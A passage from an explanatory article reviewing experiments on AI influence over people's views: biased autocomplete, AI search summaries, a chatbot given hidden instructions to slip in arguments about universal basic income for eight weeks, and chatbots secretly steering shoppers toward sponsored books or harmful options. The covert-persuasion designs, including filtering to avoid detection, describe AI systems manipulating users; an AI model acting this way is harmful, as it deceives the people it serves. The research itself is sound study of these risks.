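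In the second experiment, the effect also appeared on subjects on which people have more settled opinions. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, while those who wrote unaided did not.

The two teams overlap so much that the later work is not an independent replication of the earlier work. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because independent teams could not reproduce social priming effects that the original researchers had reproduced. But these two experiments were far larger than the original priming studies, averaging nearly 1,300 people each, and the researchers registered them in advance.

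### What the writers noticed

The participants could see the suggestions, and most read them. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, while showing them a replay of their session. Several said the suggestions were impossible to ignore. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one complained.

The team also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant spent about 250 seconds on their posts, with a suggestion on the screen for about 110 of them. Based on how often people who wrote unaided paused, Bhat and colleagues calculated that suggestions would have been on their screens for 72 seconds, so the assistant's users seem to have spent about 40 extra seconds evaluating its suggestions. They took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5%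 sooner. Two of the interviewees, however, came to trust the assistant after a few sentences and began accepting suggestions before they had read them to the end.

So these experiments provide very little evidence about subliminal or unattended exposure. Of the four kinds of awareness, they mainly test influence awareness. Many participants also lacked a form of contingency awareness, because they read the suggestions one by one and didn't notice that most of them favoured the same side.

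In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those whose opinion the assistant supported and 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted said they were not. About 20% of the second group and 34% of the first said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. In the later experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues again found that most people recognised neither the slant nor its influence.

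Each of these questions asks two things at once, so someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided could not answer the first one accurately. The division into supported and contradicted opinions is also uncertain, because it relied on people's later reports of their earlier views. The assistant had shifted those reports too, so some people it had persuaded may have been counted as agreeing with it all along.

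There is a further difficulty. If most people were unaware and people on average changed their views, it doesn't follow that the unaware people changed theirs. The aware minority might account for the whole shift. Picking out the unaware people and measuring them separately would run into regression to the mean, the problem that Shanks described. But we can work out how far the aware people would have had to move if nobody else did:

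shift needed among aware people = average shift / share of people who were aware.

In the 2023 experiment, the average shift was about 0.2 standard deviations, and at most 34% of people said the assistant had affected them. If only those people had shifted, they would have had to move by an average of at least 0.2 / 0.34, or about 0.6 standard deviations. In the first of the later experiments, the average shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and fewer than half of people were aware of being influenced, so the aware ones would have had to move by about a full point or more. Changes that large after a few minutes of writing are possible but unlikely. Some people who denied being influenced therefore probably were, although we cannot calculate by how much from these figures.

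The interviews suggest why the writers denied being influenced. One told Bhat and colleagues that the assistant had no influence "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted one criticism after another because they "weren't wrong". Both may have judged the individual suggestions well, but they couldn't judge the selection because they never saw the arguments a different assistant would have offered.

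### Why did warnings not help?

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people before they started writing that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in people's views, so the assistant can influence people even when they know it is biased.

The experiment could have missed a small benefit. If the 1,097 participants were split evenly between four groups (unaided, unwarned, warned and debriefed), the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 0.17 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for their earlier opinions. The experiment would probably have detected the effect of a warning that removed the entire shift, but perhaps not of one that removed a fifth of it.

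Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the result surprised the team, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. Nobody has established why the warnings failed here, but the experiments on repetition suggest a reason. General warnings did little in those experiments, but people corrected their judgements when told exactly what to discount. A writer who is told that an assistant favours fracking still has to work out which of their thoughts came from the assistant and what they would have thought without it.

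By the time writers are debriefed after the essay, they have put the argument in their own words and perhaps added an example from their own lives. Learning that the assistant was biased gives them a reason to distrust it, but little reason to distrust an argument they have just defended and still find convincing.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared next to the biased suggestions. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports discouraging results. In the experiment, 669 people wrote a paragraph on a political question, edited an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion, and then chose between the two. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing and again before choosing. One version of the message said that AI tends to make people's political opinions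 seem more extreme. The messages had no detectable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph, which was about 23% of the time without a message, or on how often they preferred it to their own. Although these warnings appeared at the moment of decision, they were general and did not identify what was wrong with particular sentences. The experiment also measured which text people accepted, and a warning might affect their opinions differently.

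### New information, self-persuasion or a sense of what is normal

The simplest explanation for the shift is that the suggestions contained arguments people had not thought of. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. If so, this is ordinary persuasion by one-sided information, and the writers' only mistake was to think they had seen a fair sample of the arguments.

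To test whether the information in the suggestions explained the change in views, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had one group read the assistant's arguments in a fixed list before writing. This group's views shifted less than those of people who saw the arguments as suggestions. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also concluded that additional information did not fully explain the influence.

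This is good evidence that how people encounter an argument matters, but weaker evidence about why. A suggestion appears when a writer is looking for something to say and continues their sentence, whereas people can skim a list and forget most of it. The suggestions may therefore have conveyed the information better, without the act of writing adding anything. A stricter test would show two groups the same suggestions at the same moments and let only one group write about the topic.

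Jakesch and colleagues gave another reason to doubt that information fully explains the effect. If arguments had gradually convinced people, their posts should have moved towards the assistant's side as they wrote, but the posts leaned that way from the first sentence. This is a weak objection to the informational account, because a single good argument at the start could influence the rest of the post, and the first sentence may itself contain suggested text that the writer accepted.

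The second explanation is that people persuaded themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci described three versions of this to Dolan. In *cognitive dissonance*, someone who has written in favour of fracking feels uncomfortable saying they oppose it, so they adjust their answer to match. In *self-perception*, a person who isn't sure what they think infers their opinion from what they have written. In *biased scanning*, writing brings one side's arguments to mind, and those arguments are still the easiest to recall when the survey begins. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

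According to Dolan, about 30% of participants in the first experiment used none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes still shifted. Williams-Ceci concluded that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough" to shift attitudes. This differs from the mere exposure effect that Zajonc described, because these people were reading arguments.

It also does not rule out self-persuasion, because a writer can reject a suggested sentence but keep its idea. Bhat and colleagues found that when people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in their post were about four times as high, and still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words they had typed themselves. Some people who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their subject.

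Some of that correlation must arise because the assistant continues whatever the person is already writing about. Someone who has typed a sentence on loneliness will get more suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction and bullying than people who wrote unaided, although this includes text they accepted from the assistant.

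There is also a problem with treating the people who accepted nothing as a group, because they selected themselves. Suppose that 30% of people never accept suggestions, and that they happen to be keener on standardised tests, with an average of 3.4 on the five-point scale, while everyone else averages 2.9. An unaided group contains both kinds of people and averages

0.3 × 3.4 + 0.7 × 2.9 = 3.05.

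The people who accepted nothing would then look 0.35 points more favourable than the unaided group, even if the suggestions had no effect. The bias could also go the other way. In the 2023 experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant contradicted them. If that was also true of the essays on testing, those who accepted nothing were probably less keen on tests to begin with, and the comparison would understate their shift. The main result avoids this bias because it includes everyone who had the assistant, whether or not they used it.

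A third explanation is that the suggestions gave people a sense of what is normal or sensible to say. Some interviewees treated them as a default, and one took their polished vocabulary as a sign that the writer had researched the subject. In the 2023 experiment, even among people the assistant contradicted, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But Jakesch and colleagues found little sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to agree with it. The survey had no question about what participants thought most other people believed, which would have been a more direct test. This explanation is plausible but has the least evidence.

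### Were people just giving the expected answer?

Few participants seem to have guessed that the experiment was testing the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that they followed the assistant to please the researchers. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what they thought the experiment was about, only about 14% mentioned this effect. Most thought it was about social media or how people use writing tools. In the later experiments, the survey also included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

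The warnings provide a second check on whether the shift came from people trying to please the researchers. Telling people that the assistant is biased more or less reveals what the experiment is about, so the warnings should have changed the shift if that were the cause, but they did not. The check isn't perfect, because some people may have become more compliant and others more resistant, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

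It is harder to dismiss the possibility that many people wanted their survey answers to agree with the essay they had just written, since they completed both in the same session. That would be a real effect of the assistant, but it might last only as long as the session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably transient, and Williams-Ceci's team measured only short-term effects. A later experiment followed people for eight weeks, but it used a chatbot instead of autocomplete. The autocomplete results therefore show changes in stated attitudes to particular issues, but they do not show that people's values changed.

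### Learning a bias from a machine's answers

People can also absorb an AI system's judgements without writing anything. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot traced a bias from people to a machine and back to people. Their task used sets of sad and happy faces. Exactly half of the sets were more sad than happy, but the first 50 people judged 53% to be sadder. A neural network trained on their answers amplified this bias, calling 65% of new sets sad.

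Fifty other people then worked alongside this network. On their own, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. With the network, they averaged 56.3%, rising to 61.4% in the last block of rounds. They gave each answer before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had picked up its tendency from earlier rounds rather than copying it.

People who saw another person's answers instead showed no detectable change. The network's answers were more biased than a person's, but the label also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the network was a human, participants called 55.3% of the sets sad in the last block, less than when they knew it was an AI. Labelling human answers as AI raised the share called sad to 54.6%.

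To find out whether people knew about the influence, the researchers had 120 people do another task, estimating what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Each person worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one whose estimates were about 25 points too high, and one that made large random errors. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were about two points higher than before. In a follow-up where 50 people worked only with that algorithm, the bias in their own estimates was about five points and grew over time.

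Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. Participants therefore underestimated the biased algorithm's harmful influence, but this does not show that they were wholly unaware of it.

It may also have been reasonable to learn from the algorithms. The questions about faces and dots had right answers, and someone who believes a machine is more accurate than they are should take notice when its answer differs from their own. Whether the death penalty is just has no equivalent right answer, so these results may not carry over to moral opinions.

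A third task was closer to everyday life. When asked for photos of a financial manager, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They picked white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% after a series of 1.5-second glimpses of them. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The purpose of this task would have been easier to guess, since people saw pictures of financial managers and then had to pick one. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects lasted.

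The direction of the influence depends on the system's output. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose character traits for men and women using descriptions from GPT-3.5. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotypical, and descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern.

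### AI summaries above the search results

Search engines could shift opinions even before they offered AI answers. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, participants searched for information on whether people are born gay or choose to be. The results favoured one side, and the number of participants who took that side rose from 135 before the search to 159 afterwards.

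An AI summary can influence users' attitudes even if the search results beneath it are balanced. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries drew entirely on the results, so they added no new information.

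| What people rated afterwards | Shift towards a summary of benefits (d) | Shift towards a summary of harms (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

Summaries of either kind changed attitudes, but only summaries of harms clearly changed intentions and support for policies. The difference between the two kinds was not significant, so these results do not establish that warnings of harm are more persuasive. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than summaries in the middle.

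A summary can change minds without adding information. People spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, even though there was more to read. They probably read less of the balanced results, which made the information they took in more one-sided. Xu and colleagues suggest that people used the summary as a shortcut, and that those who read it first gave it extra weight.

The pages were static, so participants could not click links or choose what to search for. Someone with a real question might read further, or might stop at the summary. The study also measured how far people's attitudes moved and what they thought of the summaries, but not whether they recognised the influence. The results are evidence, from a different team, that ordinary, visible AI features can shift attitudes by about as much as the assistant did in 2023.

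A newer preregistered experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), tested biased AI search answers about ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The bias strongly affected attitudes, and flattering the user had a smaller, separate effect. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both. Xu and colleagues similarly found that summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the issue.

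The two experiments had conflicting results on trust. In the health experiment, people who trusted AI more tended to move further towards the summary. In the voting experiment, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to biased answers, while believing that machines are good at such tasks made them more susceptible. Trust may mean different things in the two surveys, and it is too early to say which users are most at risk.

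### Writing more like everyone else

An assistant that takes no side can still change how people express themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI suggestions homogenize writing toward Western styles and diminish cultural nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to complete writing tasks related to their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians and led the Indians to adopt Western writing styles. The study measured only what people wrote during the experiment, so it doesn't show that the Indian participants came to prefer Western styles or would keep using them without the assistant.

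The largest study of this kind suggests that people often approve of the changes. Röttger and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political propositions and compare them with versions from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Participants preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

Readers who did not know which paragraphs were which rated the writers as more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale) and more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points) when they read the AI versions. The writers also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged, partly because the AI changed the weakest writing most. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points on confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than three.

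Most writers said they would not want AI to make their opinions look more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that did so. They may not have noticed the change, or they may have accepted it because the writing was clearer. Warnings about this risk made no detectable difference, so Röttger and colleagues think ignorance of it is unlikely to explain the approvals. But the warnings tested only the effect of knowing that AI often exaggerates opinions, and writers who know this may still miss the exaggeration in their own paragraphs.

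The changes also affect people who never use the tools. In another experiment, 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found their writing more persuasive, when the AI had distorted it more. These readers can see the argument they are responding to, but may misjudge how confident its author is.

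## What happens when a chatbot slips a view into ordinary use for weeks?

In the experiments on autocomplete and AI summaries, researchers chose the topic and participants saw the slanted text within minutes. Someone using a chatbot at home may go for weeks without mentioning politics. A company that wanted to spread an opinion through its chatbot would have to wait for the subject to come up or insert the opinion into an unrelated conversation.

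In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball and sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) start from this episode and ask whether a chatbot that inserted its views less obviously could change people's opinions without making them suspicious.

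### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice conversations and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another AI model could bring a summary of their preferences, so the new assistant would suit them from the start.

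For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip or looking up economic data. This gave people time to get used to the assistant, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant for the next eight weeks | Chat during the final survey |
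|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Had no such instruction | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Had no such instruction | Openly argued against the user's view of universal basic income |

*Universal basic income* is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. In the covert group, the assistant argued for it with people who had opposed it and against it with people who had supported it. For the few who were neutral, the researchers chose the direction at random.

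The instruction, under the heading "Private confidential goals", told the assistant to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, and then to mention basic income in passing, explain what it is and add one or two sentences for or against it. The assistant could do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. A second AI model checked the replies, and if a mention in the last paragraph seemed forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

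Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected views on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

The final survey asked people how far they agreed that the government should provide a basic income, whether they supported one of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. The researchers combined the three answers, each on a five-point scale, and counted movement towards the assistant's side as positive. Participants answered before the chat in the survey, to measure the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, and again after it, to measure the effect of one overt conversation.

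### Eight weeks against one conversation

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in yes-or-no support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

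If we pick one person at random from the covert group and one from the groups with an ordinary assistant, the person from the covert group will be further towards the assistant's side about 51% of the time. The figure is about 60% for the overt conversation.

The covert effect was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had registered in advance. A two-sided test would have given a p of about 0.05, so it is uncertain whether there was an effect. It is much clearer that any effect was small, because even the top of the confidence interval is only about a fifth of the overt effect. The yes-or-no figures come from an analysis the researchers added later, which counted neutral answers as opposition.

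The effect also showed no sign of building up. In seven weekly surveys, participants answered one of the three questions about basic income. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none differed significantly from zero.

The comparison favours the overt conversation in one respect, because people answered the questions right after it, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the overt effect would have lasted. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on immigration in which a chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale over five weeks. If the overt effect on basic income faded at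 the same rate, about 0.2 standard deviations would remain, still six times the covert effect.

Larger studies of overt persuasion have found effects of a similar size. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In its first experiment, chatbots raised yes-or-no support for offering illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 14 percentage points, compared with an estimated 6 for an advertisement. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 people in the UK who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved agreement by about 12 points on a scale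 from 0 to 100. These points are not comparable with the percentage points in the first study, because someone can move from 30 to 42 without changing sides. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best in the UK study, but in the American study it made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT models less persuasive, with no overall gain.

### How many people did the argument reach?

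In all of those studies, everyone in the persuasion group had a conversation about the chosen topic. Chen, Kalla and colleagues argue that this leaves out half of the problem, because voters have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it, and campaigns spend much of their money on getting voters to receive it.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then put a story about the economy in the daily news digest and added suggested conversation topics about money to the home page. They did this in all three groups, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic. Without the changes, reaching 60% would have taken about 11 more weeks.

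The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. It did so in about 3.0 conversations per person when arguing in favour and 1.8 when arguing against. It is easier to suggest a policy to someone worried about losing their job than to criticise a policy they haven't mentioned.

The assistant would have had even fewer chances with many other political topics. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, so only roughly one user in forty would have given a chatbot the chance to slip in a view on abortion.

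Low reach dilutes the average effect, and the researchers estimated by how much. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly arguing its side. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, then

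average effect = share reached × effect on people reached
0.034 = 0.51 × effect on people reached
effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.14.

This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument. That would be wrong if the instruction also changed how the assistant talked about jobs or taxes in general, or if a mention too mild to count as an argument still influenced people. Some of the 0.034 would then come from people who never heard the argument, and the effect on those who did would be smaller than 0.07. The calculation also assumes that the instruction didn't stop anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard, which is safe because fewer than 1% of people with the ordinary assistant heard one.

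### Why did the argument do so little?

If the only problem had been that some people didn't get the argument, those who did would have moved as much as people in the overt conversation, and the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual effect was about a fifth of that. So low reach roughly halved the effect, and something else reduced it by a further factor of five.

The most obvious explanation is that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a discussion. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The user was also working on something else and had no particular reason to think about the remark.

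The number of words matters, but it is probably not the whole explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with coached champion debaters. Chatbots that could write as much as they liked beat the debaters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers limited the chatbots to about 51 words per reply and made them write at human speed, they only tied with the debaters. But the debaters moved people by almost 10 points, so short messages can be persuasive when there are several of them and both sides are discussing the same subject.

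Forgetting may also explain part of the weak effect. Velez and colleagues separately analyzed the quarter of participants who, in the 24 hours before the final survey, had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income. Among them, the estimated effect on people reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but less than half the effect of the overt conversation. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, and they warn against treating it as causal because the participants' own use of the platform decided who was included.

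People expected to hear the argument more often were no more persuaded than those expected to hear it less. Comparing people by how often they actually heard it would be misleading, because those who often talk about money may differ in other ways. The researchers therefore replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment with the hidden instruction switched on, and counted how often the assistant would have brought up basic income. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest.

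This makes it unlikely that each extra remark has a large effect, but it is weak evidence against a small one. The covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034, or about 0.03 per conversation. If every conversation added that much, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third, and the margin of error for a difference between groups of this size is roughly 0.09.

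A pilot experiment on the same platform suggests that secrecy did not cause the covert message's weak effect on basic income. During the lead-in, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms and never reveal its position. The other half received a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income and close to the effect of slanted autocomplete in 2023. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks, and to 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer significant.

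The pilot was not preregistered, and its instruction was more forceful because it also had the assistant steer web searches towards favourable evidence. But it shows that a hidden slant can matter when the user is already discussing the subject, as when someone asks a slanted chatbot about rent caps. A user who wants help with a household budget is more like a participant in the main experiment.

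### What did users notice?

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the platform felt biased (0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13). Each difference is about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend the platform or to keep using it (0.11 for both). All four differences were only just statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions.

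People's behavior on the platform didn't measurably change. The covert group sent about four fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, with a margin of error of about ten, and trusted the assistant as much as the others did. Paying everyone to keep using the platform may have hidden a commercial cost, since ordinary users who become suspicious can leave.

These averages do not show whether a few people became very suspicious or many became slightly so. The survey also didn't ask what the assistant was biased about or whether it had changed anyone's mind. It therefore measured suspicion of the assistant, not whether people noticed its influence on them. Someone could have thought the assistant was pushing an opinion and still believed it had no effect on them.

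The overt chat was far more noticeable. People who had it were 1.55 standard deviations more likely than those who had chatted about autumn to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to make covert persuasion both effective and undetected just by changing a chatbot's instructions. To have more effect, the chatbot would need to raise the subject more often or argue harder, which would make users more likely to notice.

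### Would a determined company do better?

Several features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The researchers tested a single issue on which few people have settled views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues or in a major election. They paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and changed the platform to encourage talk about the economy. In ordinary use, politics is a small part of conversations with chatbots. According to Anthropic figures the researchers cite, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week in September 2026 were about elections and voting, and just under 6% were about politics, policy and social issues more broadly.

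Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller than a company could achieve. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be persuasive. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, while people may use a commercial chatbot for years. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

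Persuasion training alone would probably make little difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report a gain of at most 51% from training, which would raise 0.034 to about 0.05. That gain comes from open arguments, and nobody has tested whether training increases the effect of passing remarks by as much.

A company could also give its chatbot a general lean to the left or right instead of a position on one policy. The chatbot could then slant any conversation about politics, and the many small slants might together change users' broader values. The experiment did not test this. Velez and colleagues point out that such a lean would alter answers on many topics, giving outsiders more chances to detect it.

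### Recommending a product

Advertisers using a chatbot have an easier task. Shoppers raise the subject themselves, often have no firm preference between unfamiliar products, and may choose within minutes, so advertisers don't need to create a lasting attitude.

This kind of influence is commercially attractive. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that Microsoft began running ads in its chatbot in 2023 and that Google and OpenAI have since experimented with them. In May 2026, OpenAI was introducing ads in ChatGPT but said they would not alter the chatbot's answers.

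An early test, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 as a shopping assistant. Participants chose between two products in a hypothetical purchase, and the researchers told the assistant to steer them subtly towards one. Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choice of about 36% of people. 39% of participants did not notice any steering. The effect was stronger among them, but also significant among people who had noticed.

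People can notice a product in a chatbot's answer without realising that it is an advertisement. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as making a meal plan. For about two-thirds of them, the chatbot worked relevant products into its answers. Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of those people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that they were advertisements. When the answers carried a small "Sponsored" link, about half of the people shown it said they had not noticed it. The study measured what people thought of the chatbot and whether they felt influenced, but not what they bought.

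*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did measure choices. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. They used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

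| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

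The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Persuasion was weaker when hidden, because the models praised sponsored books less and described the others more fairly. Hidden persuasion still raised that share by 14 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot.

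These results provide stronger evidence of unnoticed influence than the autocomplete experiments do. When the chatbot was persuading without a label, only 22% of people reported any bias, but the share choosing a sponsored book was 34 points higher than with the neutral chatbot. Even if everyone who reported bias had switched because of the persuasion, they would account for only 22 of those points, so at least 12 people in 100 must have changed their choice without reporting bias. Some of them may have noticed something and not mentioned it, since a single question at the end is not a sensitive test. The same calculation is less conclusive for the hidden version, where 15% reported bias and the gain was 14 points. Those who reported bias could account for all of that gain, but only if nearly all of them had switched.

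The chatbots did not make people value their books more. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the condition, but the differences were not significant. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it. Most of them stood by their choice after learning it had been steered, perhaps because they were still happy to read the book. They might have regretted an expensive or unsuitable product more.

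People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats about the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models' use of these tactics was not randomized. But it suggests why the steering was hard to spot, since readers can notice excessive praise more easily than a short, dull description of a good book.

If so, making a chatbot compare the options evenly should help. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. In new tests, when the user briefly asked for a table, sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. These tests involved no human shoppers, and someone who suspects nothing has little reason to ask for a table.

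AI agents with hidden goals can also steer people towards options that are bad for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people rated four options before and after talking to an AI agent. One option suited their needs best and the other three were harmful in different ways. Agents with a hidden goal shifted people's ratings towards the harmful options. Giving the agents a set of established manipulation techniques did not make the shift larger.

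In the book experiment, a warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In its preregistered experiment on political issues with 1,500 people in the UK, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect. The two findings are compatible because the margin of error in the book experiment was about 7 points either way, so the warning and labels may have had no effect or may have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book, compared with about a quarter of those who used the neutral chatbot.

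## How far do failed replications reduce the worry about AI?

The chatbots in those experiments influenced people with sentences they could read, so failed experiments on hidden pictures don't make the chatbots any less effective. But the psychology does bear on the larger worry, that AI in the background of daily life could shape what people value. As an argument, that worry has four premises:

1. Exposure that people do not notice can change their preferences.
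2. AI interfaces deliver exposure of that kind.
3. The changes last or add up.
4. They reach people's values, as well as their liking for new things.

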